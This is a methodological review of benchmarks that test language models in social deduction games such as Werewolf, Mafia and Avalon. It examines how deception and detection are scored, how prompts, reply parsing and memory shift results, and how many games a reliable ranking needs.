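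*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how individual messages persuade a listener. A model in the position of a village player follows games played by language models, and the researchers record how its beliefs change after each accusation or expression of suspicion. Larger models were better at using the game's history to tell werewolves from villagers, but accusations still swayed them. Models became more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser, even when the accuser was on the werewolves' side. This effect was stronger when they already trusted the accuser, and larger models resisted accusations from players they already distrusted.

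Believing a trusted player is often sensible, so a model that changes its beliefs sharply after that player makes a false accusation hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. A fair score has to weigh the times trust misled the model against the times it helped.

### Scoring lies and suspicions separately

The deception Elo used for Among Us rises when an impostor wins, whether or not it lied. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, score individual statements instead. Their game has the same eight roles as Werewolf Arena. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether by omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. Every other player records whether they thought it deceptive, along with a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Each observer's running suspicion of a speaker follows the formula:

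new suspicion = 0.7 × suspicion of the latest statement + 0.3 × old suspicion

If an observer's running score starts at 0.4 and they rate the next statement 0.9, the score rises to 0.75. If the following statement seems harmless and gets 0.2, the score drops to about 0.37, which is below where it started. Agarwal and colleagues want the formula to capture trust that builds over time, but because the newest rating has a weight of 0.7, the score mostly reflects the player's last statement.

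Agarwal and colleagues report that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. Observers caught 48% of the deceptive statements, and about 72% of the statements they flagged were deceptive (their precision). The researchers conclude that models lie often and detect lies only moderately well.

In their detailed tables, however, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), and villagers labelled 107 of 150 (71%). Villagers have few reasons to lie in Werewolf, so they were evidently counting caution or holding something back as deception, which makes the label a poor measure of lying. The tables also seem to cover only part of the experiment. They contain 324 statements, which is ten games' worth at the reported average of 32.4 per game, but Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games.

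The detection score is also weaker than it looks. Speakers had labelled about 72% of the judged statements deceptive, so an observer who flagged statements at random would have a precision of about 72%. By the printed counts, the real observers had a slightly better precision, 77%, but their accuracy was 57%, lower than the 72% they would have reached by calling every statement deceptive. When Agarwal and colleagues compared suspicion scores directly, a deceptive statement drew more suspicion than an honest one in only 55% to 58% of random pairings, where guessing gives 50%.

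Agarwal and colleagues also report that observers flagged 57.5% of omissions, 51.4% of honest statements and 40.1% of fabrications, which contradicts their claim that observers catch fabrications more reliably than omissions. Fabrications may have drawn the least suspicion because a confident false claim sounds more forthcoming than an evasive true one. With only 28 fabrications, the result could also be due to chance.

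Most of these problems come from using the speaker's own label as the correct answer. A model that admits to every small omission looks like a habitual liar. If a model lies and labels the lie honest, it looks truthful, and an observer who detects the lie is marked wrong. Many statements in Werewolf don't need the speaker's label, because the game's record shows whether the speaker really is the seer or investigated Ann. Agarwal and colleagues released their logs, so other researchers could check such claims against the players' true roles.

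### Human play as the answer key

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes its correct answers from people. Its dataset, WereBench, covers more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show, with 48 players and 15 rule variants. In its test, WereAlign, a model receives only the public information available at a decisive moment in a game and must decide what the most valuable player on the winning side should do next.

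Each speech question has nine options. Annotators wrote the correct one by turning what the player actually said or did into a general description of the move. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the question and the eight wrong options, which human annotators then checked. It made some wrong options by changing an assumption, such as a player's role, and working out the best move under that assumption. It made others by reasoning as a biased player might, for example by trusting someone for being friendly.

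The questions cover five skills: inferring roles, choosing a strategy, handling deception, persuading, and weighing alternatives. Two further tests ask for decisions. In one, the model votes, and scores if it picks the same target as the human player. In the other, it names the players on the opposing side, and the test compares its answer with the true roles. Song and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025, asking each question five times. These are seven of them:

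| Model | Speech questions | Same vote as the human | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 64.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 60.3% | 53.9% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2% | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.8% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.7% | 36.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-5 nano, the weakest model, scored 31.7%, while random guessing among nine options would score 11%. The model therefore used some information from the transcript, although Song and colleagues call its score close to random.

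Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on the speech questions by more than ten points, but it also wrote them. A model may find it easier to reject wrong answers it wrote itself, and Gemini's other results are consistent with this. It came second in the voting test and only fifth in identifying opponents, where the correct answers came from the game's records. Having a different model write the wrong options would show how much of Gemini's lead comes from this advantage.

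The voting test is also small. All 15 scores are consistent with a test of 33 votes, each asked five times, so each vote accounts for three percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp leads Gemini by less than two votes.

The answer key accepts only the choice made by one successful player. In a published example, Player 7 is a werewolf pretending to be the guard. Under this version's rules, a werewolf can "self-bomb", revealing itself and ending the day at once. The correct answer is to hint that Player 4, a fellow werewolf, should do so now, while pointing out the seer and the guard as targets. Another option also has Player 4 self-bomb immediately but uses an earlier self-bomb by Player 5 to frame the seer. A model that chooses this option scores nothing, even though the option includes the key idea.

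Winning also still affects the score, because the most valuable player, whose moves serve as the correct answers, comes from the winning side. A lucky move can therefore count as correct. If that player voted for an innocent player and the village won anyway, a model that votes for a real werewolf loses the point.

The 15 models did best on persuasion questions, averaging 62%, compared with 44% to 46% on inferring roles, handling deception and weighing alternatives. Song and colleagues conclude that models speak fluently but struggle with strategy. However, picking a persuasive line from a list is much easier than writing one, and the wrong options may have been easier to spot in the persuasion questions.

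Song and colleagues also rewrote every speech as a neutral summary to test whether rhetoric was misleading the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score on the two decision tests rose from 49.6% to 52.9%, but its score on the speech questions fell from 57.6% to 54.9%. The summaries may have removed some manipulation and some evidence, since a player's wording can reveal their role.

### Asking a judge

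Many good moves can't be checked against a reference answer, so some researchers ask judges to rate the play. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, evaluators read whole games, including the players' private beliefs, without knowing which version of the model had played. They rated each game from 1 to 5 on its overall value, how well the players read each other, how well they influenced and coordinated with each other, how human the play seemed, and how correct the strategy was. Their instructions were to judge beliefs by the evidence available at the time and not to give a high score just because the good side had won.

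Such instructions address the main fault of WereAlign's answer key, because a sound decision can score well even if it turned out badly. But the evaluators could see the result, so it may still have influenced their scores. Hiding the end of the game would be safer. Judging how human the play seems could also penalize a strong player with an unusual style.

Model judges are cheaper, but they disagree with each other. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) had DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 100 answers in each of two open-ended tasks. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58 on one task and 0.47 on the other, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges' average scores ranked answers much as human evaluators did, so a panel of models is reasonable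 for comparing large groups of answers. But at that level of agreement, two models with close scores could easily swap ranks under a different judge.

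## What prompts, parsing and memory do to the results

The uneven rating gains after Game Arena's harness update suggest that a game's result depends on the harness, even though it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Unequal gains can change the ranking as well as the scores, so a model can pass a rival without having improved. Much of the controlled evidence of harness effects in hidden-role games comes from a single four-player version of Mafia.

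### What the prompt tells players to do

AvalonBench's prompt made lying difficult for any model that followed it closely. Its rules allow players to "make any claims during the game" and tell them to rarely reveal who they are. The prompt then gives the player's role and adds, "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game." To hide its role without faking another, a player has to avoid claiming any role. An evil player therefore can't claim to be a Servant, which is the evil side's most useful lie, and a Servant can't protect Merlin by posing as him.

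In one transcript, a quest leader tells the others that "as a Minion" he knows his team will work towards the quest's failure. Light and colleagues were puzzled that evil players kept revealing their side, because they thought the prompt had told players not to. The prompt also contained a sentence banning pretending, which probably contributed and which favours models that ignore it. Light and colleagues didn't run the games without that sentence, so we don't know how much it hurt the evil side.

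Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe their Werewolf prompt as putting "team victory over individual survival", which mainly helps models that would otherwise protect themselves. Similarly, their chess prompt includes the instruction "Play your strongest move" because a model might otherwise treat the task as a friendly game.

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) prompt all players of their four-player game, Mini-Mafia, to help their team win, "whether through persuasion, deduction, deception, or careful timing". Other testbeds give players different kinds of help.

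| Testbed | What the prompt says | Who probably benefits |
|---|---|---|
| AvalonBench | Don't pretend to be another role | Evil players whose model ignores the instruction |
| Mini-Mafia | Deception is a legitimate way to win | Models that lie only with permission |
| Game Arena's Werewolf | The team matters more than survival | Models that would otherwise protect themselves |
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us | Nobody can report a killing that has no witnesses | Impostors that wouldn't have worked this out |
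| AmongAgents | Play a given personality, such as the Manipulator | Impostors with no strategy of their own |
| Clocktower Radio | Consider several accounts of who holds which role | Good players that accept the first explanation |

### A prompt cut to 12 words

Mini-Mafia has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. In the game's only night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors each speak twice, in random order, and then vote in secret. The detective and the mafioso normally vote for each other, so the surviving villager's vote decides the game.

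Costa and Vicente model the mafioso's chance of winning, p, with three numbers:

log(p/(1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is how well the mafioso's model deceives, d is how well the detective's model gets its information across, and v is how strongly the villager's model responds to the difference between m and d. If m equals d, or if v is zero, each side has a 50% chance of winning. If v is 1 and m is 0.6 below d, the mafioso wins about 35% of games, the same as the average in the experiment. Costa and Vicente estimated m, d and v for each of ten models from 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 line-ups.

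They then replaced their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word one. It gave the names of the player, the game and the other players, and was followed, as before, by the player's memory and a request for a speech or vote. The models' deception scores under the two prompts correlated at only 0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.2. Scores from a version with the short prompt and eight rounds of discussion also correlated at 0.5 with the original scores.

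The article describes the rankings as "highly consistent" in a caption but as dependent on the prompt in the text. The text is right, because a correlation of 0.5 means that about one pair of models in three swaps places when the prompt changes, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Luck probably explains little of this. Judging by the published win counts, two runs with the same prompt should correlate at about 0.9, provided each model again played 500 games as the mafioso.

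The short prompt therefore changed the ranking. Its effect on overall deception scores is unclear, because Costa and Vicente measured each model against the average model under the same prompt. They reported this test only for deception, so the rankings for detection and disclosure may be either more or less stable.

The cut also removed the rules, most of the formatting instructions and the permission to deceive, and any of these could have caused the change. Costa and Vicente consider the result an upper limit on how much a prompt can matter, since they replaced almost all of it. But the effect could be larger with other prompts, because models have already learned the rules of Mafia in training, and a single misleading instruction like AvalonBench's might do more harm than leaving the rules out.

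*DVM* (2025) gave several kinds of Werewolf agent a target win rate. The agents that relied on prompts alone won about as often whatever the target, but with 30 games per setting, the test could have missed a shift of 10 or 15 percentage points.

The same change can also help some models and not others. In Nakamori and colleagues' experiment, strategy prompts helped GPT-4o mini's villagers but not Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The researchers suspect that Gemini's werewolves were too strong for its villagers to adapt to. The experiment didn't rank the two models against each other, but a prompt that helps one model more than another can change their ranking.

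### Replies that don't fit the format

A harness also has to decide what to do with a reply it can't read.

| Testbed | What the model must return | What happens when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AvalonBench | Ordinary prose, which a second model converts into a move | The second model produced a usable move every time in pilot games |
| Mini-Mafia | A reply that starts with a player's name or a quoted message | The harness casts a random vote or announces that the player stayed silent |
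| Game Arena's Werewolf | A structured record (JSON) with private reasoning and a public action | The harness asks again, up to a limit, and then the player forfeits the turn |

Replacing malformed votes with random ones pulls every model's score towards chance. Suppose a Mini-Mafia villager picks the mafioso in 90% of its valid votes, but 30% of its votes are malformed. Half of the random replacements will be right by luck, so its accuracy falls to 78%. A villager that is usually wrong would gain from the same rule. Under Game Arena's rule, the team loses the malformed vote instead.

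This may bear on one of Costa and Vicente's most surprising results. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst of the ten models at detection, with an accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 85.7% for the much cheaper Grok 3 Mini. In the game they use as an example, Claude Sonnet 4 plays a villager called Alice. After the detective, Diana, has named the mafioso, Alice ends her last speech with "I'm leaning toward believing Diana" but then votes to arrest Diana.

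The model may have changed its mind, named the player it trusted instead of the one it wanted arrested, or written a reply that the harness couldn't parse and replaced with a random vote. Frequent random votes would bring accuracy close to 50%. Another transcript suggests real misjudgment, since the same model, again playing a villager, votes against a detective because he referred to himself oddly. Counting the replaced votes would show how much of the low score comes from formatting.

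Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published retry counts for chess. The best-performing Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often needed more than ten. Those counts combine illegal moves with badly formatted ones, so they are weak evidence of how often the same models would fail in Werewolf, where the rules always allow a player to do nothing. The researchers didn't publish retry counts for Werewolf, but its parser accepts small errors, such as a stray comma, which should keep the number down.

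The Werewolf harness also filters violent or inappropriate language, even though the game involves choosing whom to kill. A model that writes bluntly about killing may trigger the filter more often than one that writes "eliminate". Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't say whether the other players then see an edited speech or none at all.

### Summaries and full logs

Mistakes in AvalonBench's rewritten summaries could affect a player's strategy. In one example, a Servant records two successful quests and one failure, then writes that evil needs only one more failure to win. Evil actually needs two more failures, while good needs one more success. A Servant who believed the summary could misjudge how much risk to accept.

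Game Arena instead gives each player a full log, including its own earlier reasoning, and cuts the oldest quarter if the text is too long for the model. Two cuts leave about 56% of the text and three leave 42%. The prompt lists the seer's results separately, so a cut probably removes mostly old speeches and reasoning. A model that reasons at length fills its log faster, so it may lose its record of the first day sooner than a model that writes less in the same game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

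Full logs and summaries probably help different players. Suppose Ann says on the first day that she has no special role, then claims on the third day to be the seer. A villager with the full log can point to her first statement, but one with a summary can do so only if the summary kept it. Summaries therefore make it easier for a werewolf to change its story, although they also make it harder for the werewolf to remember what it said before.

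The closest controlled tests come from Among Us. Chi and colleagues' planner, which carries a player's earlier thoughts into its next prompt, more than doubled the crew's win rate when GPT-3.5 played both sides. In Ahn and colleagues' 192 games in Minecraft, the impostors' win rate also varied with how players remembered events. Both experiments are evidence that memory changes how high models score, but not that it changes how they rank. Testing whether it changes the rankings in Werewolf would mean running Game Arena's eight models twice, once with full logs and once with summaries.

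### Who speaks last, and under what name

In Mini-Mafia, the last speaker has a considerable advantage. These are the mafioso's win rates across all 14,000 games:

| Last speaker | Games the mafioso won |
|---|---|
| Mafioso | 41.5% |
| Villager | 36.4% |
| Detective | 28.3% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 13 percentage points, or about 100 Elo points. Costa and Vicente give smaller figures, 6.0 percentage points for the mafioso and 7.1 for the detective, because they compare each player's results when speaking last with that player's average over all games. The effect may be weaker in an eight-player game, where one speech is a smaller part of the debate.

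Because the speaking order is random, each model speaks last about equally often, so the advantage of speaking last should have little effect on the ranking. It can matter more when a model's behaviour affects the order. For example, Foaster's harness calls on analysts last, so a model that prefers analysis tends to speak last. Game Arena rotates the order, but its rule tests changed other rules at the same time, so they can't isolate the effect of rotation.

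Player names matter much less. Players called Bob won 56.0% of their Mini-Mafia games and players called Diana 53.8%, a difference of 2.2 percentage points (standard error about 0.7), or about 15 Elo points. Costa and Vicente also report a mild bias towards male names, but the gap is 0.4 percentage points, less than its standard error. The harness assigned names at random, so the bias towards Bob should add some luck to each game without favouring any model.

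Gender may matter more when players are told about it. *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025) quotes a model that protected Player 4 because he was the only other male player. Another model inferred that a female player probably wasn't a werewolf because the werewolves were male. These examples show that models can use gender in their reasoning, but not how often it decides a game.

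### Style and language

In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a speech matters when its content stays the same. DeepSeek's chat model played all seven seats in 30 games of Werewolf. The researchers saved each game at the start of every day, then replayed the day with one player's speeches reworded. Some versions used simpler or richer English, and others were more or less polite. Automatic checks confirmed that each version named the same players and recommended the same action as the original.

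Across 4,335 replays, rewording what a speaker said in simpler or richer English did not change how reliable the other players thought the speaker was. Each rewording changed votes about four percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did, but neither effect remained significant after Li and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

The politeness test is flawed because its rewriter did not reliably preserve meaning. When it turned a direct statement into a hint, both human reviewers agreed that the meaning had survived in only one of 13 cases. The experiment also used a single model, so it can't show whether wording affects how models rank.

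In its replays with no rewording, 14.2% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A researcher who changes a prompt, replays a game once and counts the changed votes will therefore find some even if the new prompt has no effect. That rate is close to the highest Decision Change in Du and Zhang's sheriff experiment, 15.1%, although their measure counts only switches to the sheriff's choice.

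These results are consistent with the suggestion that villagers in Werewolf Arena found werewolves by their style. In Li and colleagues' games, the player with the unusual style could be on either team, so style didn't reveal a player's team as it could in a match where one model plays a whole team.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) studies 12-player Werewolf matches in Chinese. In one match, a werewolf calls two matching reports *tai qiao*, "too much of a coincidence". A dictionary of emotional language counts *tai* ("too") as emotional, although the player is weighing evidence. Word counts can therefore mislead even within one language. To isolate the effect of language on a ranking, researchers would need to have the same models play the same deals under translated prompts.

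### Sampling and reasoning settings

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. AvalonBench used 0.1, at which a model almost always chooses the most likely word. Mini-Mafia used 0.7, and Xia and colleagues used 1.0. Game Arena uses each company's default, so its models may play at different temperatures. Costa and Vicente tried 0.5 and 0.9 in pilot games and found no significant change in win rates, though they don't say how many games they ran.

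The amount of reasoning seems to matter more. On Clocktower Radio, changing the reasoning setting moved some models' scores by more than the gap between first and eighth place, so it can easily change the ranking. One model run at two settings is better treated as two players. In Mini-Mafia, for example, GPT-5 mini ran with minimal reasoning effort in at least some of the line-ups, so its scores there may not apply to its other settings.

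### Models that avoid lying

A model can score badly in an evil role because it lies poorly or because it avoids lying, and a win rate doesn't distinguish the two. Milkowski and Weninger suspect that training for factual accuracy made their Llama 3.2 impostors evasive in Among Us. They didn't test that explanation by, for example, comparing versions of the model with and without safety training.

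Mini-Mafia offers some evidence against the idea that reluctance to lie explains Llama 3.2's results. Llama 3.1 8B, a related model, was the weakest mafioso of the ten models and won about 20% of its 500 games in the role. But it was also the weakest detective, and it never revealed its role in 69.9% of those games. A detective only has to tell the truth, so reluctance to lie can't explain that failure. Llama 3.1 8B may be too vague to play either role well, and the same could be true of Llama 3.2.

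Stronger models lied readily in Mini-Mafia. Almost every mafioso accused by the detective accused the detective in return, and one played by DeepSeek V3.1 claimed to be the detective and invented an investigation. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 won 37% and 36% of their games as the mafioso, behind only DeepSeek V3.1's 40%. If safety training made the Claude models reluctant to lie, they still outscored most of the others. However, every model's prompt named deception as a way to win.

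The 12-word prompt did not give models permission to deceive, and their ranking as deceivers changed. Some models may lie less without permission, but the change could also be due to the rules missing from the shorter prompt. Deleting only the reference to deception from the long prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

An outright refusal is also easy to mistake for a formatting error. If a model playing Mini-Mafia replies that it won't deceive anyone but doesn't put the reply in quotation marks, the harness announces that the player stayed silent. In Game Arena, a model that keeps refusing in plain prose forfeits its turn. In both cases the results make the model look like a weak werewolf, and only the raw replies show that it refused the role.

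## Chance, role assignment and the number of games a ranking needs

A weaker model can rank above a stronger one by luck, even when the prompt is fair and the harness parses every reply correctly. A doctor may happen to protect the werewolves' target on the first night, or a model may draw the werewolf role more often than its rivals. These differences average out over many games, but several rankings in hidden-role games are based on 60 or fewer games per model.

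### What 30 games can show

In AvalonBench, GPT-3.5 won 66.7% of its games as the Assassin with discussion, against 61.8% for the bot. Light and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, but the number of games is enough to calculate them. GPT-3.5 won 20 games out of 30. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured win rate and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.667 × 0.333/30) = 0.086

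Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 84%. This shortcut is inaccurate for small samples, so statisticians often prefer a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) for GPT-3.5's win rate is 49% to 81%, and the bot's 61.8% is well within it. At its usual rate, the bot would have won 18 or 19 of the 30 games, so GPT-3.5's lead is about one and a half games. Confirming the same difference in win rate would take about 770 games.

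The same formula gives these intervals for other results:

| Result | Wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AvalonBench: bot as Assassin | 618 of 1,000 | 59% to 65% |
| AvalonBench: GPT-3.5 as Assassin, with discussion | 20 of 30 | 49% to 81% |
| AvalonBench: GPT-3.5 as Assassin, no discussion | 8 of 30 | 14% to 44% |
| AvalonBench: Llama 2 as Assassin, with discussion | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
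| Werewolf Arena: any model that won three of five games on one side | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| Foaster: GPT-5 | 58 of 60 | 89% to 99% |
| Foaster: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 of 60 | 51% to 74% |
| Foaster: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 of 60 | 39% to 64% |

Thirty games are enough to establish a large difference. Without discussion, GPT-3.5 was clearly a worse Assassin than the bot. With discussion, it never won by failing three quests, while the bot won that way in 42.7% of games. A player who won that way at the bot's rate would have a 0.573³⁰ chance, or about one in 18 million, of going 30 games without such a win.

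AvalonBench's results for the Servant are harder to judge, because neither of GPT-3.5's win rates, 22.2% with discussion and 11.1% without, is possible in 30 games. Both rates are possible in 9, 18 or 27 games. 27 is the most likely, which would mean that three games in each setting crashed or were left out for some other reason, but Light and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

Whether the results show that the model plays worse than the bot depends on the true number of games. Three wins in 27 games give an interval of 4% to 28%, which is below the bot's 38.2%, but one win in nine gives 2% to 44%, which includes the bot's rate. With discussion, even six wins in 27 give an interval of 11% to 41%, which also includes it. The gap between 22.2% and 38.2% could therefore be due to chance, although Light and colleagues present it as clear evidence that the model plays worse.

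In Foaster's ranking, the intervals for the second and third models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, overlap. Overlap alone doesn't prove a tie, so an interval for the difference is a better test. Pro's win rate is 11.7 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 9 points, so the interval runs from 6 points in Flash's favour to 29 in Pro's. Reliably detecting a real difference of 11.7 points would take about 280 matches per model, or nearly 1,000 in total for seven models, compared with the 210 that Foaster ran.

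Luck also gives equally good models different win rates. If seven equally good models each played 60 matches, the top one would typically win about 59% and the bottom one about 41%. GPT-5's 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's 15% are far outside that range, so their places at the top and bottom of Foaster's table are secure.

### The luck of the deal

In Werewolf, role assignment adds to the luck. Under the standard rules, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the village won 73.4% of self-play games, so the werewolves won 26.6%. With two werewolves in eight seats, an average player is a werewolf a quarter of the time and should win

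0.75 × 73.4% + 0.25 × 26.6% = 61.7%

If the same player happens to be a werewolf in 30% of its games, it should win

0.70 × 73.4% + 0.30 × 26.6% = 59.4%

The player loses 2.3 percentage points without playing any worse. Bad luck of this kind is common in small samples. About one model in five would be a werewolf at least 30% of the time over 60 games, but almost none would over 1,000 games.

Fairer rules also reduce the effect. Under Game Arena's final rules, where the village won 56.7% of games, the player would lose only 0.7 points from the same bad luck.

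A tester can remove this luck by having every model play each role as often as the other models do. Suppose eight models play a block of eight games and each moves one seat along after every game, while the roles stay with the seats. Every model then plays two games as a werewolf, one as the seer, one as the doctor and four as a villager. The tester has to reshuffle the models between blocks, or the same models will keep being paired as werewolves. If one game crashes, the roles in its block are no longer balanced.

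Balancing roles saves more games when the teams are more uneven. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. Under the standard rules, this is 0.236 for a player who gets random roles and wins 61.7% of games, and 0.195 for a player who always has the same role, whether villager or werewolf. Role assignment therefore accounts for about 17% of the variance, and 830 games with balanced roles give about the same precision as 1,000 with random ones. Under the final rules, balancing roles saves only about 1% of games.

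A tester can correct for role luck afterwards without running extra games, by calculating a model's win rate on each team and combining the two with the proper weights of 75% and 25%. The equilibrium rating also starts from win rates by role, so an uneven deal doesn't bias it. But the rates for rare roles are less certain. A model that plays 1,000 games is the seer in only about 125, so its win rate in that role has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

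### How many games it takes

Before running a test, a researcher can work out how many games it needs. Suppose a model truly wins 55% of its games in a balanced setting where an average model wins 50%. The researcher wants a test that wrongly reports a difference only 5% of the time when none exists, and that detects this model's advantage 80% of the time (80% power). The number of games is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]²

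The first term in the brackets is 0.98 and the second is about 0.42. Dividing their sum by 0.05 gives about 28, and squaring the unrounded figure gives about 780 games. Those games would cost about $40,000 at the roughly $52 per game that Patel spent on Blood on the Clocktower.

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of games:

| True win rate | Elo lead over an average model | Games needed |
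|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |

These figures are for comparing one model with a known standard. Ranking two models against each other takes about twice as many games for each, because both win rates are uncertain. Distinguishing a model that wins 55% of its games from one that wins 50% would then take about 1,560 games per model.

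In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' Werewolf Elo ratings, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 are 2 points apart, which means the higher-rated model should win 50.3% of their matchups. Confirming that lead would take about 240,000 independent results between the two.

A ranking also involves many comparisons. Eight models form 28 pairs, so if all eight were equally good and the researcher tested every pair, one or two pairs would probably seem different by chance.

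Even a very large experiment can leave neighbouring models tied. In Plomecka and colleagues' ten-game ranking, 147,015 matches separated 691 of the 741 possible pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard. A reader can trust that a model near the top is better than one near the bottom, but usually not that the 15th is better than the 16th.

### Loops in the results

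With too few games, the results may contain loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits them. Three equally good models will form such a loop by chance a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of head-to-head results are loops.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted these three-model loops in random samples of their Werewolf games. Samples of 1,000 games contained 2.05 loops on average, while samples of 31,472 games contained 0.05. Eight equally strong models would produce an average of 14 by chance, so even 1,000 games reveal much of the order.

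A thousand games also provide only about 375 head-to-head results between any two models, assuming the models fill the seats equally often, and some of those results come from the same game. For models as close as Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2, each result is almost equally likely to favor either one.

The loops nearly disappeared in the larger samples, which suggests that most of them were due to luck and that a single ranking describes these eight models well. Loops caused by real differences in style, as in rock-paper-scissors, should have persisted. However, the count combines results across roles and teammates, so it would not show whether one model's werewolves were unusually good at fooling another model's villagers.

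### Mirrored matches

Mirroring reduces luck by giving both models the same conditions. In Game Arena's poker, for example, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffle the decks for a series of 100 hands in advance. The models play the series twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, so neither benefits from better cards overall.

Plomecka and colleagues found that treating mirrored games as pairs made the confidence intervals about 10% narrower in poker and 12% narrower in bargaining, the same effect as playing roughly 23% and 28% more games. Across all ten games, though, the average interval was no narrower.

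Using a fixed random seed would probably have limited benefit in Werewolf. The seed can repeat the roles and the speaking order, but the models write different speeches, so games with the same seed soon diverge.

Mirrored matches also separate models less often when the game favors one side. In Light and colleagues' self-play games, evil won 83.3% of the time. If two equal models played mirrored matches at that rate, the same side would win both games in 72% of pairs (0.833² + 0.167²), so each model would have one win. If the village won 56.7% of games, as it did under Game Arena's final Werewolf rules, this would happen in 51% of pairs.

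### Bootstrap intervals

Wilson's formula gives an interval for a win rate but not for a complicated rating. The usual method for ratings is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing games, so it takes computing time but no new games. The intervals in Game Arena's Werewolf table were produced this way.

Researchers have to resample whole games, because results from the same game depend on each other. Counting a werewolf's loss to six villagers as six independent games would make the interval for the model's werewolf play about √6, or 2.4, times too narrow. When Plomecka and colleagues counted each two-against-two game as four results, their average interval shrank from 13.8 Elo points to 12.7 without any added information. For poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resample whole 100-hand episodes, because a model's play in one hand depends on what it saw in earlier ones.

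Bootstrap intervals can also mislead when there are very few games. A model that won all five of its games would win all five in every resample, so its interval would run from 100% to 100%. For the same five wins, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 57% to 100%.

GPT-5 mini's interval in the Werewolf Elo table is also misleading. The model has a rating of zero and an interval of 0 to 0, but its strength is no more certain than any other model's. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the lowest model to zero in each calculation, so the other intervals show the uncertainty in each model's lead over GPT-5 mini. Plomecka and colleagues avoid this by shifting the ratings from every resample by the same amount. In their chess table, the last model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has a rating of zero and an interval of −111 to 78.

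Two models can sometimes be ranked with reasonable confidence even when their rating intervals overlap. In Game Arena's Werewolf ratings, Gemini 3 Flash Preview is at 124 (116 to 132) and Claude Opus 4.5 is at 110 (103 to 119). The intervals overlap by three points, but the 14-point gap is about 2.4 times its standard error if the two errors are independent, so Flash is probably the better player.

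### Spending games on close matches

Closely matched models need many more games to rank than mismatched ones, so playing the same number of games between every pair is wasteful. Plomecka and colleagues use an adaptive scheduler, which repeatedly recalculates the ratings and assigns fewer games to pairs whose order is already clear.

For each pair, the scheduler divides the gap between the two ratings by its standard error and converts the result into a confidence q that the leading model is really ahead. A gap of two standard errors gives a q of about 0.98. Up to 0.95, the pair keeps its full target. Above that, the scheduler keeps this fraction:

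1 − [20(q − 0.95)]³

Suppose the original target is 100 games and q is 0.98. The term in square brackets is 0.6 and its cube is 0.216, so the new target is 78 games. If the pair has already played 60, the scheduler schedules 18 more. If q were 0.99, the target would be 48 and no more games would be needed. The target can rise again if later results lower q.

The scheduler played 147,015 matches instead of the 384,200 needed for every pair to reach its target, which cut the cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their target, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

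To check whether the saving harmed the ranking, Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament of 6,120 games between 18 models. The scheduler needed an average of 1,462 games and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly. However, it was no better at finding the winner. The top two models were only 7 points apart in the full tournament, and the scheduler ranked the runner-up first in 77.5% of replays.

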